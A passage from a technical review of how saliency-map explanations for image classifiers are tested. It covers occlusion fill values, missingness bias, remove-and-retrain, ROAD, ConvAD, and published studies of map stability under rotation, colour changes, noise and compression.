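Jain and colleagues call this problem missingness bias, a change in the prediction caused by the look of the fill rather than the loss of what it covers. When they covered different parts of a flatworm photograph with black squares, which can look like a crossword grid, a ResNet-50 classified the results as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. The answer was wrong whether they removed the most important, least important or randomly selected patches.

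They then measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels. On the intact images, the ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. With half of each image blacked out at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predicted class changed rapidly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

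A convolutional network needs some value in place of the missing pixels, because its filters slide across a complete grid. A vision transformer can work with any set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches. Their transformer, ViT-S, kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing. When its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one; in one case, it classified a flatworm as a sea slug.

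This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. The advantage comes from dropping tokens, so a tester who blacks out pixels for a transformer may not get it. It also doesn't help someone whose deployed classifier is convolutional, because a clean test of a different network doesn't validate that classifier's map.

The bias also makes comparisons between explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues took four LIME maps for each image: one made for the network under test, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for the other type of network, and one at random. They covered the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. For the ResNet-50, all four maps, including the random one, changed the prediction at about the same rate. For the transformer, its own map changed the prediction most often, followed by its copy's map,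 and the other two had little effect. A poor result from a deletion test on a convolutional network may therefore be very weak evidence about the map's quality.

### Choosing a fill value

No fill for the covered patch is neutral in every image. Black stands out in a bright photograph but may be invisible in the dark part of an X-ray. Grey or the image mean is less conspicuous but still has sharp edges. Blur softens the edges but keeps the colours, and a yellow smear may be enough for a classifier to recognise a canary. Generated content looks the most natural, but the generator may replace a dog's head with a new one, so the classifier's probability stays high and the head seems unimportant. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, also object that a generator adds a second black box to the one under study.

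The colour of a patch filled with 0 depends on how the software normalises the image. With the ImageNet values, 0 is the average colour of the dataset and black is about −2.

Methods that cover patches internally have the same problem. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for the same images with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed almost as poorly as random ones. Chanchal and colleagues used maps from ReX, a search method based on a theory of causation, to look for the smallest set of pixels in ImageNet photographs that keeps the original class when everything else is covered. The table gives the average share of the image that this set took up when it also had to keep more than 90% of the original confidence.

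| Fill value | ResNet-50 | RegNetY-12GF | EfficientNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20.3% | 10.2% | 18.3% |
| Maximum | 21.8% | 9.7% | 18.5% |
| Zero | 11.0% | 6.3% | 17.4% |
| Mean | 13.0% | 6.7% | 17.4% |

Changing the fill doubles the size of the explanation on the ResNet-50 but hardly affects its size on the EfficientNet-V2. Even when explanations are the same size, they can contain different pixels. For a photograph of an ibex, Chanchal and colleagues show four fills that each led to a different set of pixels on the EfficientNet-V2. The network classified every set as "ibex", although none contained any part of the animal. The researchers found no fill that was best for all networks and datasets. A tester should therefore repeat an occlusion test with at least two fills that look different, and distrust a result that appears with only one.

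### Retraining after removal

A more thorough remedy is to make the fill familiar. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest attributions, with the average colour.
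3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network has seen the fill throughout its training, so the fill alone shouldn't confuse it. If accuracy still drops sharply, the removed pixels probably contained information the network needed. Hooker and colleagues compare each explanation method with a random order of pixels and with an edge detector, neither of which depends on the classifier.

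Removing pixels in random order shows how much difference retraining makes. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the same network fell to 0.5%, but a retrained one reached 63.53%, so most of the drop didn't come from lost information. Several common explanation methods appeared to work when Hooker and colleagues skipped retraining, but did no better than random removal when they retrained the network.

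Retraining takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, at five levels of removal, and also ran the reverse test of keeping only the top pixels. They needed 540 altered datasets and trained five times on each, for a total of 2,700 runs. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, the 900 ImageNet runs alone would take about two years on the same hardware. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three runs each, and uses the tiny images of CIFAR-10 because that many runs on ImageNet were infeasible.

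### What retraining measures

The more serious objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose every dog photograph in a dataset has a watermark, and the classifier recognises dogs only by the watermark. A faithful map highlights the watermark. ROAR removes it from all images and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the dogs themselves, so accuracy stays high. The test therefore rates the watermark as unimportant, although the original classifier used nothing else. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that removing features without retraining tests a particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

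Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the original one and that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy. They address redundancy by removing different fractions of the pixels, since accuracy should fall suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone. In the watermark example, accuracy would fall only when the dogs were removed as well, and that still wouldn't show what the original classifier had used.

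An artificial dataset of theirs shows the same gap. Each example has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the class:

$$x_i = 0.1\,(a_i z + \epsilon) + d_i\,\eta$$

The class depends on whether $z$ is above zero, and the weight $a_i$ is zero for all but the first four features, so only those four are informative. The weights $d_i$ are the same for every example, while $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random noise. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

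But the noise $\eta$ is large and appears in all 16 features, so a linear model can use the twelve uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Those twelve contain no information about the class by themselves, but the original model relies on them, and deleting them breaks it. The retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly identifies which features contain information about the class, and the test without retraining gives a defensible answer about which features this model used. A saliency map is usually meant to show which features the model used.

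A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. The original network never had this cue. If a map outlines each dog precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new network can recognise the dog from the hole's shape. Accuracy then stays high, so an excellent map gets a bad score.

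### Filling from the neighbours

ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, is meant to remove the visible hole without retraining. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise, because a perfectly smooth patch would reveal where pixels were removed. A missing pixel between values of 0.4 and 0.6 becomes roughly 0.5, which is hard to tell from the surrounding image. Because ROAD uses the original classifier, it takes far less computation than ROAR, and its result applies to the model being explained.

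Filling in removed pixels with the average of their neighbours works best when the removed pixels are scattered. If a whole head is missing, the pixels around its edge contain no information about the middle, and the fill becomes a smooth blob. Removing the pixels marked by a map of solid regions therefore destroys more information than removing the same number of pixels marked by a scattered map, even if both maps are equally faithful.

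There is some evidence that ROAR and ROAD favour smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both tests. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), an explanation method with detailed maps did slightly worse on ROAR than methods with smooth maps. Smoothing the detailed maps closed the gap, although smoothing adds no information about the classifier. ROAR and ROAD are therefore safest for comparing maps of similar coarseness.

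### Training with covered patches

Another option is to train the classifier once on covered images and then test it. Random erasing, a form of data augmentation, replaces a random rectangle in some training images with other values. The patches in an occlusion test should then be less unlike the images the network was trained on.

Jain and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which they blacked out a random half of the patches during training. The retrained ResNet changed its predictions much less often when they removed patches. Its own LIME map now ranked first of the four compared, so the deletion test had started to work. The same training made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens, which already handled missing patches well.

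Retraining the network with random patches covered takes one training run, whereas ROAR needs one for every method, level and repetition. It also avoids a problem with ROAR, where the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, because the patches covered in training are random. This works only if the retrained network is the one people will use. If it is a stand-in for a deployed classifier, the test is again run on a different model. A network trained with black squares may also not be used to grey ones, so the test should use the same fill as training.

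### Switching off features inside the network

Activation-Deactivation, the method of Chanchal and colleagues, blocks the effect of covered pixels inside the network instead of changing the pixels themselves. Their version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, sends a mask through the network alongside the image. At each convolution, it computes the share of each unit's inputs that comes from the uncovered part of the image. If that share is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, it sets the unit's output to zero. ConvAD needs no retraining, and when nothing is covered, the network behaves exactly as it did before.

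The difficulty lies at the edge of the patch, where a filter sees covered and uncovered inputs together. Take a row of seven positions with the middle three covered, a filter three positions wide, and $\tau = 0$, the setting in all their experiments:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered before the filter | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Share of uncovered inputs | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
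| Active after the filter | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The gap shrinks from three positions to one, and the next filter closes it. A gap of 16 positions likewise closes after eight such filters, if no layer in between changes the grid size. Chanchal and colleagues call the mixing at the edges leakage. Raising $\tau$ keeps the gap open longer, but it also switches off units that see part of the remaining image. Scattered single pixels are the hardest case, because almost every filter then straddles an edge.

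ConvAD was tested on three convolutional networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. For each image, it found a small set of pixels sufficient for the prediction. The set was then pasted onto 100 other backgrounds, and robustness was defined as the share of these for which the network still gave the original class. ConvAD reportedly did 30–40% better on average than the alternatives, and its sets transferred up to 22% better to other networks. Keeping the original class was much harder on real photographs than on plain colours. With the strictest confidence requirement, about 20% of ConvAD's sets kept their class on photographs.

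Some of this advantage may come from size. For the RegNetY-12GF in the table above, ConvAD's sets took up 15.9% of the image, compared with 6.3% to 10.2% for the fills. A larger piece of an ibex is more likely to look like an ibex on any background. Chanchal and colleagues use the same argument to discount the good transfer results of a rival method with huge explanations. On the ResNet-50, though, ConvAD's 23.8% is only slightly above the 21.8% for the maximum fill, so size matters less in that comparison. Testing sets of equal size would show how much of the advantage comes from size.

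ConvAD needs access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks. It is a good second check for someone who has that access but can't retrain the network. If a region matters both under a grey patch and under ConvAD, the patch's appearance is unlikely to be why the region seems important.

### Augmenting the covered images

Valois and colleagues observe that most modern classifiers train on augmented images, so they combine occlusion with the kinds of changes used in training, such as rotations and colour shifts. They cover each 64 × 64 patch of the image in turn, make 32 augmented versions of the result, and collect the network's features from the layer before classification. They do the same for the uncovered image. Each collection of features spans a subspace, a set of directions that summarises how the features vary, and the patch's attribution depends on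 the angles between the two subspaces.

When the original image and the image with the patch covered each give a single direction, the attribution is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The attribution is 0 if covering the patch leaves the direction unchanged and 1 if it turns the direction by 90 degrees.

The method also samples patch positions according to the size of the gradient and discards patches that overlap too much, so 256 patches are enough for good results. With 32 augmentations per patch, this still requires 8,192 runs of the network for one image.

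On the ImageNet validation images, averaged over three networks, the results were close to those of plain occlusion with a sliding patch of the same size:

| Measure | Plain occlusion | Valois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.331 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| Minimal size (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.231 |

Minimal size, which Valois and colleagues introduced, is the share of the image that must be added, in order of attribution, before the features nearly match those of the full image. Their method does better than plain occlusion on this measure but slightly worse on the two standard ones, deletion and insertion. They argue that the standard measures favour methods that use the class probability, which theirs doesn't. Without the class probability, its map can't show which class a region supports. In an image of a dog beside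 a cat, a change in the features may concern either animal or neither.

The published algorithm also sums the scores of all patches covering a pixel without dividing by the number of patches. Because it places more patches where the gradient is large, a pixel can gain importance from the sampling alone. Augmentation may make the altered images more like the training data overall, but it doesn't remove the square of zeros that each patch leaves.

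### Revealing more of the image

An occlusion test can also be run in reverse, starting with only the explanation visible and uncovering more of the image. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a loggerhead turtle. A vision transformer recognised the turtle from the patches that LIME ranked highest, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef". An explanation that seems sufficient by itself can therefore fail when more of the image is visible.

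Write $\alpha$ for the set of visible patches and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ for all the sets that add at most $r$ patches to it. The explanation is hard stable at radius $r$ if the predicted class survives every one of these additions. Soft stability asks how often it survives:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[\text{the class for } \alpha' \text{ is the same as for } \alpha\big]$$

Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and show the top 25%, which is 49. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of the other 147, and the number explodes for larger radii, so they sample additions at random. To estimate $\tau_r$ within an error of $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of missing by more, they need

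$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs of the classifier, regardless of the number of patches. Because there are far more ways to add three patches than one or two, 98% of the samples at radius 3 reveal exactly three.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random choice of patches. Maps that look alike can still differ in stability. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches, but SHAP's selection was clearly more stable.

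The stability rate describes how the prediction responds to a fixed map, and doesn't show whether the map would change. It also compares the larger selection of patches with the smaller one, not with the full image. If a network predicts "maze" from 49 patches and again after three more are uncovered, the rate is a perfect 1, whatever class it gives the full image. With only a quarter of the patches visible, far more of the image is covered than it took for Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 to stop recognising it. The tester should therefore first check that the visible patches alone give the original class.

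Jin and colleagues also find that a mild form of averaging improves the rate, especially for ResNets. They run the classifier on 32 copies of the image, each missing a random selection of patches, and average the outputs. Accuracy drops little as long as each patch is kept with a probability of at least one half. The improved rate applies to the averaged classifier, so anyone relying on it has to deploy that classifier and do 32 runs per prediction.

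## What published tests have found

Five studies published since 2023 have tested saliency maps with the kinds of change described above. They used different images, networks and perturbations, so their results are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Images | Networks | Explanation methods | Changes to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tětková and Hansen | 500 ImageNet photographs | 3 | 8 | brightness, hue, saturation, rotation, scaling, shift |
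| Daroya and colleagues | 5 datasets, including birds, flowers and satellite images | 8 | 7 | rotation, shift, mirroring, and changes of colour, contrast and sharpness |
| Tětková and colleagues | 400 barley grains for each of 2 defects | 2 | 13 | the same six as Tětková and Hansen, and small random perturbations |
| Repetto and colleagues | test sets of 3 medical datasets | 8 | 10 | speckle noise, JPEG compression, reduced contrast |
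| Kanamugire and Djoumessi | 100 blood cells | 4 | 4 | Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur |

Integrated Gradients is the only method that appears in all five.

### Colour changes and rotation

Tětková and Hansen made the most direct comparison between colour and geometry. The table gives their robustness ratios for a ResNet50 on the 391 photographs it classified correctly. The last three rows are different combinations of LRP rules.

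| Method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.127 |
| Input times gradient | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.126 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.209 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.819 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.434 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 1.053 | 0.796 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.480 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.691 |

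Every method did worse under rotation than under a change of hue. The same holds for brightness, except that EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat did slightly better under rotation. Scaling the photograph by up to 11% gave gradient maps a ratio of 0.122, and shifting it by up to 6% gave them 0.246.

A ratio of 0.127 is close to complete failure. The average probability fell by only about 10% at the worse end of the range, so the prediction's stability score was probably above 0.9. That puts the map's average correlation at about 0.12. This average includes the unrotated photograph, whose map has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the average for the rotated photographs alone is lower.

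Input times gradient did as well as the plain gradient under hue changes and rotation but worse under brightness changes. The formula for brightening predicts a difference of this kind.

The two LRP variants with "Flat" in their names were more robust to rotation than the third. The flat rule divides a first-layer neuron's relevance equally among all the pixels that feed it, a 7 × 7 square in a ResNet50. This blurs the map, and interpolation changes a blurred map less, so part of the advantage may come from the blurring.

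Two other convolutional networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2, showed similar tendencies, and a second ResNet50 trained with less augmentation differed very little from the first.

A year later, Tětková and colleagues repeated the experiment on images of single barley grains. They trained one small convolutional network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection that can turn the grain pink, and another to detect skinned grains, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks classified about 96% of the test images correctly. In each cell below, the first ratio is for pink fusarium and the second for skinned grains.

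| Method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.863 / 0.838 | 1.002 / 0.883 | 0.364 / 0.317 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.973 / 1.004 | 0.978 / 0.931 | 0.444 / 0.448 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.947 / 0.899 | 1.069 / 0.935 | 0.630 / 0.485 |
| Deconvolution | 1.059 / 1.050 | 1.128 / 1.037 | 0.420 / 0.333 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.914 / 0.927 | 0.912 / 0.953 | 0.704 / 0.718 |

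The gap between colour and rotation appears again, but gradient maps did much better under colour changes than they had on ImageNet. One reason is that the test was milder. The grain networks' confidence fell after much smaller changes, so the brightness range shrank from ±95 to ±10 for pink fusarium and ±20 for skinned grains. The milder test can't be the whole explanation, because the saturation ranges of ±55 and ±50 were not much narrower than ImageNet's ±70, yet the gradient's ratio for saturation rose from 0.354 to 0.894 and 0.871. The images are also far simpler, each showing one centred grain on a masked background.

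The paper also lists ratios for LIME and SHAP, but they match the gradient's to three decimal places in all twelve cases. This looks like a copying error, so those figures are unreliable.

The rotation results suggest that the correlation drops mostly at small angles and changes little after that. The gradient's ratios were similar for pink fusarium and skinned grains, although the rotation range was ±40 degrees for the first and only ±8 degrees for the second. If the correlation fell steadily with the angle, the wider range should have given a much lower ratio.

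Daroya and colleagues similarly found that scores barely varied with the strength of a geometric change but did vary with the strength of a colour change. In the 2025 study of concept explanations, a 10-degree turn altered the explanations more than a 180-degree turn did. All these results would be expected if interpolation caused much of the harm, since a 5-degree turn needs it as much as a 40-degree turn does. But none of these experiments isolated interpolation, and the two grain networks may simply differ in how they respond to rotation.

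### Noise, compression and contrast

Repetto and colleagues tested explanation methods on skin images, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They applied eight methods to four convolutional networks, and two others to four transformers. Of their three corruptions, reduced contrast gives the cleanest evidence because it hardly affected the networks' accuracy. The convolutional networks classified 90–93% of skin images correctly with reduced contrast, compared with 91–93% before.

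The table gives results for a ResNet50 on skin images. Its original accuracy was 91%. The other columns show the average SSIM between the saliency maps of the original and altered images.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
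| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Reducing the contrast lowered the network's accuracy by only one point, but the gradient maps had an average SSIM of just 0.36. Accuracy can stay level while some predictions become wrong and others become right, but such changes would have to be very common to explain an average that low.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of measure. The same gradient maps scored 0.82 on convolution density agreement, which tolerates small shifts, while SmoothGrad scored 0.77. Neither score is impressive, since even a flat map can reach 0.69.

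Oddly, SmoothGrad's scores barely depend on the corruption. Its SSIM was 0.62 after a change that lowered the network's accuracy by one point and 0.61 after one that lowered it by 18. Its Euclidean distance was just as constant, at 9.54 for contrast, 9.59 for JPEG and 9.60 for speckle. A likely reason is the random noise that SmoothGrad itself adds. If this noise alone lowers SSIM to about 0.6, the corruptions did almost no further damage and the score understates SmoothGrad's stability. Comparing two runs on the same image would show whether it does, but Repetto and colleagues don't report this comparison.

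Grad-CAM++ does not score highest on every network. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it had an SSIM of 0.58 under reduced contrast, while SmoothGrad had 0.82. The network's accuracy was 93% before and after the change.

On ConvNeXt, input times gradient and DeepLIFT have identical scores in all nine combinations of dataset and corruption. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline image, but in this network it probably reduces to the same calculation as input times gradient, so their agreement doesn't count as two separate results.

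JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, lowered the accuracy of most networks. VGG16 was an exception on chest X-rays, where it classified 96% of the compressed images correctly, compared with 95% of the originals. Its gradient maps still had an SSIM of only 0.35, and its Grad-CAM++ maps 0.73. Reducing the contrast of skin images produced the same pattern.

For transformers, Repetto and colleagues used AttnLRP, an extension of LRP, and combined Grad-CAM++ with LibraGrad, which adjusts how gradients flow back through the network. Which method scored higher depended on the measure. When they added speckle noise to skin images, AttnLRP had the higher SSIM on a standard vision transformer (0.72 against 0.45), but LibraGrad had the higher convolution density agreement (0.80 against 0.55). A possible explanation is that LibraGrad kept its highlight in roughly the same region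 but changed its strength or fine detail.

Repetto and colleagues also designed small changes specifically to disturb the maps without changing the prediction, and these affected every method to some degree.

In May 2026, Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested malaria classifiers with the kind of noise and blur a cheap microscope might produce. Each network was 100% accurate on the unaltered cells.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-B0 |
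|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.35 | 82% | 75% | 59% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.50 | 73% | 70% | 51% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 5% of pixels | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 20% of pixels | 91% | 99% | 74% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 30% of pixels | 92% | 94% | 63% |
| Blur, 21-pixel kernel | 91% | 89% | 83% |

One published test on parasite images compared saliency maps using Spearman's rank correlation. For Grad-CAM, the correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption. With noise at σ = 0.05, the highlight stayed in the same place but was weaker and more spread out. At σ = 0.50, it had moved substantially. Blur changed the maps less than noise did, probably because it keeps the parasite's coarse shape.

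The change at σ = 0.50 is weak evidence against the maps, because EfficientNet-B0 did no better than chance at that noise level. The results between mild and severe noise are more worrying. All three networks still classified at least 90% of the cells correctly at σ = 0.10, and Kanamugire and Djoumessi report that the correlations declined even under moderate Gaussian noise, except on ResNet-18. They don't define "moderate" and show the correlations only as graphs, so the study is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular threshold.

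The paper's abstract warns that saliency maps become unreliable even when predictions remain accurate, while its results section finds that the maps' stability closely follows the network's confidence. Both can be true if confidence falls before accuracy does, as happened with ResNet-18. When 5% of the pixels were white or black, its accuracy was still 100%, but its average confidence had fallen from 0.975 to 0.934.

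However, one of their confidence figures doesn't fit their definition of confidence as the probability of the true class. For a vision transformer at σ = 0.50, they report an accuracy of 57% and an average confidence of 0.826. With two classes, a misclassified image gives its true class a probability of at most 0.5, so the average can't exceed 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.785. The reported figure may instead be the probability of the class the network predicted. In that case, the transformer's average confidence was high even though it misclassified 43% of the cells, and a clinic couldn't rely on low confidence to warn of errors.

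The grain study also tested the maps with small random perturbations. Tětková and colleagues measured average sensitivity, which is the average distance the map moves, so lower is better. For pink fusarium, Guided Backpropagation scored 12.2, compared with 4.2 for the gradient and 1.3 to 1.4 for the LRP variants. Under rotation, however, the method was much more stable than the gradient. Guided Backpropagation may be unusually vulnerable to fine noise, or the difference may come from measuring distance instead of correlation.

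### Stability compared with faithfulness

Tětková and Hansen also ran a pixel-flipping test. They turned the highest-ranked pixels black, up to 20% of the image, and scored each method by how far the probability of the target class fell. All three LRP variants combined good stability with high pixel-flipping scores, while Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution scored low. On stability alone, Guided Backpropagation would have ranked first, with ratios averaging 0.93 over all six changes, just ahead of EpsilonPlusFlat at 0.91.

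The low scores did not surprise the researchers, because earlier theoretical work had found that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution partly reconstruct the image and depend little on the model. A reconstruction rotates with the photograph whatever the classifier does, which could explain why Guided Backpropagation did so well under rotation, but not why Deconvolution did badly.

Blacking out pixels in a convolutional network's input can also cause missingness bias. The training included random erasing at a low rate, but random erasing covers solid rectangles, which look quite different from scattered black pixels.

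The grain study shows that the result for Guided Backpropagation can depend on channel pooling. These are the pixel-flipping scores for pink fusarium, where higher is better and the fill was the image mean:

| Method | Mean pooling | Maximum pooling | Maximum absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.697 | 0.390 | 0.304 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.741 | 0.412 | 0.357 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.100 | 0.388 | 0.431 |
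| Deconvolution | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.256 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.407 |

Guided Backpropagation is among the worst methods tested when the channels are pooled by their mean, but the best when they are pooled by their maximum absolute value. The size of its attributions seems to locate the important pixels, while their sign puts them in the wrong order. For the gradient, by contrast, discarding the sign cuts the score by more than half. EpsilonPlusFlat changes little with the choice of pooling. Tětková and Hansen don't state in their 2023 paper how they pooled the channels, so it is unclear how far their verdict on Guided Backpropagation depends on that choice.

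The best method also depends on the defect and the test. With mean pooling, SHAP scored 0.755 on pixel flipping for skinned grains but only 0.091 for pink fusarium. On IROF, which removes whole segments instead of pixels, SHAP was the best single method for pink fusarium, with a score of 0.475. Tětková and colleagues suggest that IROF favours LIME and SHAP because both methods already work with segments. Pixel flipping puts them at a disadvantage because pixels within each segment have tied scores.

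They also ran pixel flipping on the human annotations. The marks for skinned grains scored 0.499, similar to many of the explanation methods, but those for pink fusarium scored only 0.180. The network that detected pink fusarium apparently relied on something other than the areas the annotator had marked, so a map that closely matched the annotation could have misrepresented what the network used.

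In Kanamugire and Djoumessi's malaria study, maps made from clean images by all four methods did better than a random order on the insertion test, on all three convolutional networks. The maps were therefore informative before noise was added, so their later instability matters more than it would if they had never reflected the classifier.

### Where the rankings agree and conflict

Results are more consistent across studies for the worst methods than for the best. Gradient and input times gradient had the lowest average ratios on ImageNet, gradient ranked last overall for both grain defects, and Repetto and colleagues list both methods among the more vulnerable. The main exception is that gradient scored fairly well on convolution density agreement.

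Tětková and Hansen rank LRP highest, while Daroya and colleagues rank Grad-CAM highest. Neither study tested the other's top-ranked method, so the results don't contradict each other. The grain study included only Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, and Repetto and colleagues used LRP only on transformers. None of the five studies compared EpsilonPlusFlat with ordinary Grad-CAM on the same network.

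Daroya and colleagues tested the widest range of settings. They pre-trained four network architectures with and without labels, then trained all eight resulting models on five datasets, giving 40 combinations. Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 26 of them (65%). BlurIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that follows a path of increasingly blurred images, had the highest in nine. Grad-CAM's overall lead was small: it averaged 64.66%, compared with 63.23% for BlurIG. Integrated Gradients came third with 61.33%.

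Every method's average score was higher on transformers than on convolutional networks. The difference was mostly in sensitivity, so it doesn't show that transformers' maps are more stable. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, consistency was slightly higher on convolutional networks.

Grad-CAM++ also performed very differently on the two convolutional networks, which the average does not show. It scored 60–67% on ConvNeXt, higher than on either transformer for every dataset, but only 40–45% on ResNet50. Comparing only ConvNeXt with the transformers would suggest that Grad-CAM++ works better on convolutional networks.

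Repetto and colleagues found the opposite order for Grad-CAM++ under reduced contrast, with an SSIM of 0.95 on ResNet50 and 0.58 on ConvNeXt. Both findings can be true if the maps on ResNet50 hardly ever change, even when the prediction does. A method can therefore rank first in a study that measures only stability and last in one that also tests whether the map changes with the prediction.

Grad-CAM performed poorly on fine-grained categories with one network in particular. The table gives the COSE for CUB200, a dataset of bird species that often differ only in small details.

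| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.01% | 60.61% | 62.51% | 64.80% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.05% | 61.20% | 64.02% | 60.42% |

Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too large to reflect the small features that distinguish species. This fits the result on ResNet50, but on ViT-B/16 Grad-CAM was the best of the seven methods. Its weakness on birds therefore depends on the network as well as the method, and is little reason to rule out Grad-CAM for a vision transformer.

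Published tests also disagree about SmoothGrad. It ranked fifth of seven on COSE, but Repetto and colleagues call it the most robust method overall for convolutional networks. Their assessment also covers changes designed to disturb the maps, on which SmoothGrad did well. In their appendix, they name Grad-CAM++ as the best method for natural corruptions alone.

Combining many metrics into one ranking doesn't remove such conflicts. Tětková and colleagues sorted their metrics into three groups: stability under the six changes, other measures of quality, and agreement with the annotations. They ranked the methods within each group and then averaged the reciprocals of the ranks:

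$$\text{MRR}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(m)}$$

EpsilonPlusFlat ranked first of 14 methods for both defects, pink fusarium and skinned grains. Other methods ranked much less consistently. Occlusion maps came 12th for pink fusarium and third for skinned grains, while LIME came sixth and second. EpsilonGammaBox, which is a variant of LRP like EpsilonPlusFlat, came second to last for skinned grains, so a recommendation to "use LRP" is too vague to follow unless it names the variant.

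The formula also gives heavy weight to a single first place. A method that comes first in one group and last of 14 in the other two scores 0.38, while one that comes third in all three scores 0.33, though most users would probably prefer the latter. Tětková and colleagues filled in missing results, such as those for occlusion maps under rotation, with the median of the other methods. They advise repeating the whole procedure for any new data or model, and the differences between two defects of the same grain support that advice.

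### Which changes each study covered

None of the five studies used noise, rotation, colour changes and occlusion together as tests of stability.

| Study | Noise | Rotation | Colour or contrast | Covered pixels or regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tětková and Hansen | no | yes | yes | faithfulness only |
| Daroya and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tětková and colleagues | small random perturbations | yes | yes | faithfulness only |
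| Repetto and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kanamugire and Djoumessi | yes | no | no | faithfulness only |

The grain study comes closest, but its random perturbations were slight and it removed regions only to test faithfulness. It also used different measures for noise and rotation, so its results can't show which disturbs a map more.

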